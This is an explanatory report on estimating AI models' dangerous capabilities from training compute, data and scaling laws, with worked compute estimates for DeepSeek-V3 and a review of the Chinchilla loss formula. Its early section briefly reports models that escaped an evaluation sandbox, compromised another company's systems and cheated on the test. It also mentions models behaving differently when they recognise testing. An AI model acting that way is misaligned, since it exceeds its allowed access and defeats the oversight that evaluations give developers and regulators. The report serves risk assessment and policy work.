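# Estimating the dangerous capabilities of AI models from training compute and data when they cannot be tested

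## What has to be estimated, and when a model cannot be tested

The dangerous capabilities of an AI model are abilities that could enable large-scale harm, such as skilled help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. The usual way to check for them is direct evaluation, in which testers run the model on tasks that require the ability in question and try hard to elicit its best performance. Sometimes nobody can do this, or nobody outside one company can, but a government or a safety researcher still has to form a view. They then have to reason from the amount of computation the developer used for training, the amount and kind of data, and the training methods. The question is how much they can infer about the model's dangerous capabilities from those inputs, and how far anyone should trust the answer.

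### When there is no test to run

The clearest case of a model that cannot be tested is one that has only been planned. Waiting to test the finished model is risky because a finished model is hard to take back. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models (the numbers that make up a trained model) at around one terabyte and describes verifiably deleting weights as an unsolved problem. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) adds that training a model with harmful goals and using it inside the company could itself lead to catastrophe, so a test after training may come too late. Information about the inputs is available earlier. Developers budget large training runs carefully, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024)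 points out that one can estimate the computation in advance from the model's design and the planned amount of data.

A foreign or secretive developer may be unwilling to let outsiders test a finished model, but outsiders can sometimes still learn about the developer's computing hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on large training runs partly because they use so much computation that they are easier to monitor, though it also calls this computation a "highly imperfect proxy" for risk. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies do not necessarily disclose the amount of training computation or even track it exactly, so this figure may also be unavailable.

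Companies also build models that they keep for their own use. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were making heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2", apparently stronger than its top model, Mythos, and that it had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Five months earlier an accidental data leak had revealed another Anthropic model, the company's most capable at the time, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*. In November more than two dozen people told Mills (2026), for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Business Today's summary of that story, *'Stop training new models'*, described the unreleased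 models as reportedly far more capable than the public ones. Outsiders can learn from such an account that the unreleased models are reportedly stronger, but not how they score on tests.

Disclosure rules help only a little so far. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks how a model is used in development. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither specifies what developers should reveal about these deployments. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee internal systems, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. It is also unclear whether companies examine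 internal systems as thoroughly as the ones they release, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025).

Some tests are hazardous. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recounts the incident and argues that safe tests cannot, and should not, perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises. Testers therefore have to infer what a model could do in those settings from less realistic tests. Anthropic's cyber evaluations stopped for a time, but the company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that they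 were running again under new safety measures. A milder obstacle is that tests in which a model carries out long research or programming tasks need a lot of computing infrastructure and are difficult to run reliably.

There are also more models than anyone could test. Many developers train the same model a little further, each producing a new version, and Heim and Koessler consider it extremely burdensome to repeat the evaluations every time. They propose filtering models first with a measure that is easy to obtain, so that testers can focus on the few models most likely to matter.

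Often a model can be tested, but only partly. Outside evaluators frequently get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. An estimate from training compute and data can then help check a test score that looks too low.

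### How developers make a model

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training. Text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes a body of text that often runs to trillions of tokens. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts.

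Pretraining loss measures how badly the model makes these predictions on text it has not seen. If *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token, the loss is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens in the test text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. If the probability were always one quarter, the loss would be about 1.39. Some papers call this loss log-perplexity.

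A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer uses to train a model. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is the number of FLOP the chip can perform per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, so at full speed it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

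After pretraining, a model is good at continuing text but awkward to use, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning, they reward the model for good answers or completed tasks, for example when a program confirms that its solution to a mathematics problem is right. In 2024, when this later training usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. That advice is now outdated, because by early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* was attributing improvements increasingly to later training and to extra computation at the time of use.

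A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. The same weights can score very differently depending on how careful the elicitation is, so this report uses "direct evaluation" to mean both the test and the elicitation.

### From inputs to a dangerous capability

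An estimate from inputs follows a chain:

inputs → pretraining loss → general ability → a particular dangerous capability

Compute, parameter count and data predict the pretraining loss. The loss predicts general ability, meaning performance across many kinds of task. General ability, together with whatever one knows about the training material, predicts a specific skill such as finding exploitable flaws in software.

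Each step in this chain is less reliable than the one before. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate loss to the inputs, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* says this predictability is what makes compute a reasonable proxy for capability. Ability is harder to predict from loss. Heim and Koessler mention tasks on which larger models did worse, though performance on some recovered at still larger scale, and abilities that seemed to jump while loss fell gradually. The jumps are partly due to scoring, because a test that accepts only exactly right answers hides partial progress. The last step, to dangerous capabilities, depends most on choices that can't be inferred from compute or loss, such as removing hazardous biology from the training data or training the model intensively on code. CSIS observes that developers favour skills that are easy to check, like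 coding, and gives this as one reason why cyber threats are materialising faster than biological ones.

Moderate errors add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that each quantity in the chain has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it, that the relations are linear, and that each quantity depends on earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. The correlations then multiply, so the inputs correlate with the dangerous capability at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Even though each link is strong, nearly half of the variation in dangerous capability between models is left unexplained.

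So an estimator should enter the chain as late as the evidence allows. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capability, ranks three indicators by rising fidelity and cost: training compute, benchmark scores, and tests of dangerous capabilities. Anyone with a secretive developer's benchmark scores can skip the first two links. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues suggest that developers disclose whether an internal model is a variant of a public one. That would help in a similar way, because the public model could serve as a reference model, meaning one that people have already tested and can compare with the untested one. Some training methods bypass the early links. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the student can gain abilities that its own training compute would not predict.

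Even a correct estimate at the end of the chain is not an estimate of harm, which also depends on the actor. In CSIS's account, harm becomes feasible only if the actor's expertise, money, materials and access, together with what AI adds, are sufficient. In one study that CSIS cites, nonexperts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. However, a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage work. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about those of late 2026, but it shows that help on paper does not always lead to better results in the laboratory.

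Safeguards and access affect risk as much as the user does. Two models with identical weights have the same abilities, but one may be available only through a monitored service that refuses dangerous requests, while anyone can download the other and remove its refusals. Risk also depends on society's defences and on the number and skill of the people who want to do damage. For these reasons, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats training compute as a more distant proxy for risk than capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy.

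### Four kinds of conclusion

People can make these estimates for quite different purposes, and evidence that is more than enough for one conclusion may be nearly useless for another.

The least demanding estimate is a ranking of models. If a developer trains two models by the same recipe and gives one of them ten times the compute, that model will very probably have the lower loss and the greater general ability. Many uncertainties affect both models alike, so they cancel in the comparison. Fewer cancel when the models come from different developers, whose data and methods differ. A ranking does not establish whether either model is dangerous.

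A lower bound is a claim that a model has at least a certain level of capability. In direct evaluation, a single success is enough to establish one, since a model that finds a class of software flaws has that skill. Estimating a lower bound from training inputs requires a comparison with a tested model. If the tested model can troubleshoot laboratory protocols at the level of an expert, an untested model with more training compute, newer methods and similar data probably can too. MAIAM's advice that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling" fits this use. The estimate can still be wrong, most obviously when the developer of the untested model has filtered the relevant material out of the training data.

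Some forecasts give a date by which a model will reach a given ability, for instance "a developer will be able to automate most AI research by the end of 2028". They require estimates of the inputs the ability needs and of how fast those inputs grow. Training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2023, by Heim and Koessler's figures. If an ability required 100 times today's compute, with methods unchanged, models would reach it in about 3.3 years at that pace. If it required 300 times, the date would slip by less than ten months. An error in the growth rate can matter more, since at tenfold growth a year the original wait shrinks to two years. Such forecasts can therefore be roughly right even when the estimate of the compute needed is fairly crude, provided that the trend holds and the ability depends on scale. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current tests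 can supply reliable warning, since the milder abilities that testers watch for might appear at the same time as the dangerous ones, or after them.

The remaining kind is an upper bound, such as "this model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon." It needs the strongest evidence because it is a claim about every way of using the model. A single success refutes it, but even many failures don't prove it, since they may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, where OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning software that lets it use tools and work in steps. It exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Treating the original score as an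 upper bound would have underestimated even the model's first-attempt success rate by a factor of 14.

How high an upper bound on a model's capabilities must be depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for misuse, the bound need only cover what human attackers could get the model to do, so testers might in principle establish it by being better than the attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no tester had found. Current methods do not establish even the bound for misuse with confidence. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which scientists and officials from 13 countries helped to prepare, concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible. In August 2026, OpenAI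 was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

Inputs can still support an upper bound on a model's capabilities when it is very far behind a model that has been tested. A model with a thousandth of the compute of one that failed a thorough test, and with no special training in the subject, is unlikely to pass it. Heim and Koessler's filter uses similar reasoning to treat the great majority of smaller models as highly unlikely to pose large-scale risks. *Small models, big threats* (2026) questions how long that will hold and describes compute alone as an increasingly limited proxy for risk. Distillation is a good reason for this doubt, because a small model that had learned from a much stronger one could fall well below the filter's threshold and go untested.

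## Estimating training compute from outside

Estimating dangerous capabilities from a model's inputs starts with training compute, which developers often don't disclose. Outsiders can estimate it in two standard ways. One is to multiply the size of the model by the amount of text it processed, and the other is to multiply the number of chips by how long and how fast they ran. If a developer has disclosed enough for both, outsiders can check one estimate against the other.

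### Multiplying parameters by tokens

For a language model, the first method comes down to a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters used for each token, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the computer multiplies an input by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to reduce the error. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs so that the correction can continue to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward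 pass, so together they add 4 per parameter. Updating the parameters takes relatively few operations, because developers usually do it only once per large batch of tokens.

D counts a token every time the model processes it. The European Commission's guidelines for AI developers (2025) include the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained for 164 passes over a dataset of 61 billion tokens. D is therefore about 10 trillion, and using the size of the dataset instead would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

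For mixture-of-experts models, P should count only the parameters that are active for each token. Many recent models have this design, in which most of the parameters sit in separate blocks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. The other experts still take up memory, but they do no multiplications for that token and are not updated by it.

The formula also leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones in the same passage. For a large model, this is a small part of the total unless the passages are very long.

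### Multiplying chips by time

The second method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of FLOP per second the manufacturer lists for one chip, and utilisation is the share of that peak the chips achieve. Large training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of models, gives a typical utilisation of 30–50% for large runs.

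It is easy to use the wrong peak speed for a chip. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, so a recent Nvidia chip has roughly twice the peak speed in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. Specification sheets may also list a higher figure that assumes many of the numbers are zero, and Epoch AI considers that figure irrelevant to training. Some software also counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation instead of two. Any one of these mistakes can put an estimate off by a factor of two. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design when it can, because an estimate from hardware usually requires a guess about utilisation.

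### Both methods on DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its model DeepSeek-V3 for an outsider to use both methods. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it processed 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining. The first method gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

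DeepSeek also reported that training took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, where a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. It has slower connections to other chips but the same peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips had run at full speed, they would have performed:

(2.788 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP

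At a utilisation of one third, this comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as the first estimate.

The agreement is informative because it requires a utilisation of a third, which is an ordinary value. One could make almost any two numbers agree by choosing the utilisation afterwards, but someone who knew only the GPU hours and used Epoch AI's 30–50% range would have estimated between 3.0 and 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a range that includes the first method's answer.

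The GPU hours include 119,000 for training the model on longer passages and 5,000 for post-training, while the 14.8 trillion tokens cover pretraining alone. Counting only the pretraining hours raises the implied utilisation from 33% to 35%. The number format matters more. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, as *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also describes. Measured against the 8-bit peak, the run's utilisation was only about 17%. An outsider who combined that higher peak with the usual assumption of one-third utilisation would have estimated 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the right answer.

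### When the developer discloses nothing

Many leading developers publish neither parameters nor GPU hours. Outsiders then have to use indirect evidence, and the errors get much larger.

The number of chips a company has roughly limits the compute it could have used, but a single model may take only a small part. DeepSeek reportedly held about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*), but it trained V3 on 2,048. If all 50,000 had run for the roughly 54 days of V3's pretraining, at the same speed per chip, the total would have been about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 24 times the real figure. Counting only the chips a company owns can also understate its compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the capacity that each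 of five leading developers uses, whoever owns it. Those totals combine research, training and serving customers, so an estimator still has to guess how much went into one model.

Outsiders can estimate the size of an undisclosed cluster from its power draw. Epoch AI calculates a cluster's power draw by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.82 for the rest of the server equipment and, in 2025, by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. An H100 rated at 700 watts thus needs about 1,380 watts, so a 100-megawatt data centre could run about 73,000 of them. If they all trained one model for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. This estimate would be too low if the site used newer chips, which do more arithmetic per watt, and too high if the site were half empty or busy with other work.

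Spending can be converted to compute in much the same way. At $2 per GPU hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed in its own accounts, one dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 FLOP on an H100 at 40% utilisation. A $30 million training run would then use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This fits one of the few public checks on such estimates. According to a note posted by Willison (2025), after a 2025 article about Sonnet 3.7 appeared, Anthropic told the writer that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model.

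Estimates based on spending usually go wrong by attributing too much of it to one model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost "a few $10M's", though reports had put the cost in the billions. The gap between the company's total spending and the cost of a single model has since become very wide. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page. At the same $2 per GPU hour, that would buy 7 × 10^27 FLOP, but the money also paid for research and for serving customers.

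The price of using a model hints at its size, since a model with more active parameters costs more to run. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd treats the roughly fivefold higher price of Anthropic's Mythos as some evidence that the model is about five times larger. Even if that is right, its training compute remains uncertain, because compute also depends on the number of training tokens. A model five times larger needs five times the compute if the number of tokens stays the same, and 25 times if the developer increases it in proportion, as developers often do.

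In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov described how an estimate of this sort can fail. Nesov had guessed, partly from prices and likely profit margins, that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and had processed 120 tokens for each, which gives about 3 × 10^26 FLOP under the formula. In December 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that outsiders were overestimating its compute, Nesov lowered the guess to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Nesov had assumed that the chips serving customers ran at 60–70% utilisation and now thinks 40% is more likely. At lower utilisation each token costs more to produce, so the same price implies a smaller model. The revised figure is also a guess, but the change shows how quickly errors compound. The parameter count fell by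 a factor of only 1.4, but this roughly halved the compute estimate because the number of tokens depends on the parameter count. Halving the ratio of tokens to parameters halved the estimate again.

Output speed gives a different limit on size. To produce a token, the chips normally have to read every active parameter from memory. Suppose eight chips can each read 3 trillion bytes per second and a user receives 100 tokens per second. The chips can then read at most 240 billion bytes per token, enough for 240 billion parameters at one byte each. But outsiders rarely know how many chips serve the model or how many bytes each parameter takes. The calculation also fails if the model drafts several tokens at once, which DeepSeek-V3's design supports. Output speed can't be used to estimate the number of training tokens, so it can at best supply one of the two numbers the first method needs.

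As a last resort, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is public, then uses the curve to estimate the compute behind an untested model's published scores. It checks the curves against scores it held back and combines the result with whatever it knows about the developer's hardware. This works best when the models use similarly efficient methods, because a developer with better methods would reach the same scores with less compute, and the curve would overestimate how much it used. Epoch AI therefore compared leading language models from 2024 only with models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

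### How wide the error bars should be

Epoch AI's public database covered over 3,700 models in late November 2026. It gives each model's figures one of three labels, each standing for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31, so the top of the speculative range is almost a thousand times the bottom. The speculative label covers some well-known models. For OpenAI's GPT-4, Epoch AI had to estimate the hardware and the length of training from second-hand reports alone. Each model's label reflects the least certain of its compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than the label suggests.

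A missing utilisation figure does not by itself move an estimate out of Epoch AI's "confident" category, because utilisation usually falls within a narrow range, but a missing number format can. MedBERT's developers, for example, reported training the medical model for one week on one chip but omitted the number format, which alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of 4. Epoch AI rates such estimates as "likely".

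An estimator can build such a range by combining the uncertainty in each input. Suppose someone knows the number of chips to within a factor of 2, the training time to within 1.5, the peak speed to within 2 and the utilisation to within 1.3. If all four errors went the same way, the estimate could be off by up to a factor of 7.8. If the errors are independent, they will usually cancel in part, and the combined 90% range is about a factor of 3. (The logarithm of the combined factor is the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of the four factors.) Independence is often doubtful, though, because someone who believes a rumour about a giant cluster will probably also believe in a long training run.

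### What to count

Two careful people can disagree about the compute of a fully documented model because they may count different things. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which the law firm Paul Weiss notes are non-binding, are the most detailed public attempt to settle what to count. Developers use them to work out whether a model exceeds the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act. The general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the Commission asks for an estimate accurate to within 30%. That is reasonable for a developer with access to its own records, but an outsider who assumes 40% utilisation when the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 50% has already used up most of that margin.

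Reinforcement learning counts under this rule, and it takes more operations per token than the standard formula gives. The model first generates answers, at 2 operations per active parameter per token, and the developer then trains on them at the usual 6. If the developer keeps only one answer in ten, generation takes 20 operations per active parameter for each token used in training, for a total of 26. Chip utilisation also tends to be lower when a model is generating answers than in pretraining, so a hardware estimate that applies the pretraining rate to these hours will be too high.

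Synthetic data is text that a model generates for training. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including for samples that the developer discards, unless the data is publicly available. It does not count the compute used to train the stronger "teacher" model in distillation. For example, DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into DeepSeek-V3 from a model in its R1 series. Under these rules, V3's total includes the compute that the R1 model used to write private training examples, but not the compute used to train the R1 model. DeepSeek's tally of GPU hours does not list either separately.

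The Commission also excludes evaluations, reward models (which score answers during reinforcement learning) and exploratory research that produces only knowledge. The same reasoning would exclude a failed run whose weights the developer throws away, but an outsider estimating compute from a cluster's chip time would count it. This was not a problem with V3, since DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model. The Commission also excludes computation that chips repeat to save memory. If they redo the whole forward pass, they perform 8 operations per parameter and token, of which only 6 count.

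When a company builds on existing weights, the Commission adds the compute that went into those weights to the new model's total. A fine-tuned version of V3 therefore starts at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, however little compute the fine-tuning took.

Epoch AI's simpler scheme adds pretraining and post-training compute together, as it explains in an essay written with Google DeepMind staff, and leaves out supporting work such as generating synthetic data. It also includes the compute of any pretrained model the developer built on, and has a separate column for fine-tuning. The main difference from the Commission's scheme is therefore that Epoch AI leaves out the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which can be substantial. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating the data took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. Both schemes count every operation equally whatever its number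 format, so an 8-bit run and a 16-bit run can have the same total even though the 8-bit run takes about half the chip time.

When an estimator compares two models, using the same counting scheme for both matters more than which scheme it is. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to V3, which took about a fifth as much compute as the pretraining. Including the reinforcement learning gives R1-Zero a total of about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, whereas the rule Heim and Koessler proposed, which counts only pretraining, would give it the same total as V3.

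### Signs of a bad estimate

The quickest way to check an estimate is to calculate the utilisation it implies. Someone who put all 671 billion of V3's parameters into the formula would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP. To do that much computation in the reported GPU hours, the chips would have had to run at six times their peak speed, so the estimate must be wrong. An implied utilisation of 80% is physically possible but should also raise suspicion.

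One can run the same check on the number of tokens, and it gives an implausible result for one of the Commission's own examples. The guidelines describe an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 GPU hours on H100s, assume 50% utilisation, and calculate 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. For the first method to give that total, the model would have had to process about 108 trillion tokens, three times the 36 trillion that is the highest number for any other model in the guidelines. If it processed 36 trillion, utilisation was only about 16%. Small models may use such chips inefficiently, or the GPU hours may have included other work, such as running a teacher model. Either way, the published figure is probably several times too high.

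An estimate also deserves little trust if it has no range, or if its author doesn't explain whether it includes reinforcement learning. Epoch AI marks the compute figures that it inferred from benchmark scores and advises researchers to exclude them from studies of how benchmark scores depend on compute. The same caution applies when assessing dangerous capabilities. If an analyst infers a developer's undisclosed compute from its model's scores and then predicts the model's abilities from that compute, the prediction adds error but no information beyond what was in the scores.

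## Predicting pretraining loss, and what loss says about ability

After estimating training compute, preferably split into parameters and tokens, researchers predict the pretraining loss with a scaling law, a formula whose constants they fit to the results of many smaller training runs. The formula is most useful to a developer planning a larger version of a model it already knows how to train. It is less useful to outsiders because the constants depend on data and methods that they usually can't see.

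### The formula

The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters (P in the compute formula above) and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants.

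E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. After "she ordered a cup of", for example, the next word might be "tea" or "coffee". A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast the terms shrink as the model and its data grow.

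The original constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these exponents, doubling the parameters cuts the first penalty by 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the second by 18%. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

Now suppose the developer has ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly, so that parameters and tokens both grow by √10, or about 3.16 times. The model then has 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens:

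L = 1.69 + 0.0564 + 0.1182 ≈ 1.865

The fall of 0.07 in loss raises the probability that the model typically gives the correct token (the geometric mean) only from 14.4% to 15.5%. But it removes 29% of the gap between the model's loss and the floor, below which no amount of compute can reduce the loss.

The even split was Hoffmann and colleagues' main finding. In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan had published a scaling law and recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. For ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Kaplan's team had trained every model with the same number of tokens and the same learning-rate schedule. (The learning rate is the size of the adjustments in training, which developers reduce towards the end of a run.) A model's loss partway through a long schedule is higher than it would be at the end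 of a schedule of the right length, so the team underestimated how well short training runs could work.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above, with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of tasks. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore differ in loss by almost as much as a tenfold increase in compute would lower it, so an estimator should try to find the number of parameters and the number of tokens separately.

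The original constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They found two causes. The published paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because the original team had averaged the errors across runs instead of summing them. One of that team's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explained the very narrow error bars, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected constants imply an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

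In the worked example, the loss predicted with the corrected constants falls from 1.974 to 1.921. The original and corrected fits differ by less than 0.06 on the loss of either model. They differ proportionally much more on the larger model's remaining distance from the floor, which is 0.175 in the original fit and 0.104 in the corrected one. A formula can therefore predict the next model's loss fairly well and still be a poor guide to how much further loss can fall.

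### When the prediction holds

The formula works best when the new model has the same data, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and training recipe as the models used to fit the formula, and is not much larger than they were.

The constants depend on the dataset. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to losses on C4, a public collection of web text. Its constants predict a loss of 2.02 for a model of Chinchilla's size and token count, compared with 1.97 under the corrected fit. That difference is about as large as the effect of a tenfold change in compute. The floor can vary much more. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), it is about 1.86 for Wikipedia and 1.37 for Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written educational text. A model with a loss of 1.6 on Cosmopedia could easily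 be worse than one with a loss of 2.0 on Wikipedia.

Training methods also matter, because better ones reach a lower loss with the same N and D. Some changes in method make it unclear what N should be. Hoffmann and colleagues studied dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, the corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.95 if N is the 37 billion active parameters and 1.89 if it is all 671 billion. The actual loss on comparable text could fall outside that range, because DeepSeek's methods are also several years newer than those Hoffmann and colleagues studied.

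Predictions get worse as they reach further beyond the fitted runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Hoffmann formula on models larger than those used to fit it and found that its predictions were poor and got worse as the gap in compute grew. *Skaling* (2026) reports that on one set of training runs the formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. A newer formula was hardly more accurate that far out when both were fitted to the full set of runs. When both were fitted to only an L-shaped selection of the runs, the Hoffmann formula's error was six times that of the newer one.

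The fitted runs also need to cover a range of tokens per parameter. If every run uses the same ratio, N and D always rise together, and the fit can't separate their effects on the loss. It then matches its own runs well but predicts poorly for a model with a different ratio. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage* gives an example on Wikipedia text where a related formula explained 98.5% of the variation in the runs used to fit it, but only 61% in a set of held-out runs.

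This is a practical problem because developers have moved far from Chinchilla's ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers train a smaller model for much longer because it is cheaper to run afterwards. DeepSeek-V3 processed 400 tokens per active parameter. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that fits based on typical ratios overestimate how much the extra tokens help in very long training. An outsider who applies such a fit to a small, heavily trained model will therefore tend to predict too low a loss and think the model is better than it is.

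An outsider should trust predicted differences in loss more than predicted values. If a developer plans a model with ten times the compute of its last one and the same methods, the formula gives a reasonable estimate of how much the loss will improve. The predicted loss itself is hard to interpret unless someone has measured other models' losses on the same text.

### OpenAI's figures

Until recently, leading developers rarely published such measurements. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released log-perplexities (pretraining losses) for the company's base models, which are models as they stand after pretraining, going back to GPT-3.5 (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki, 2026). The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase.

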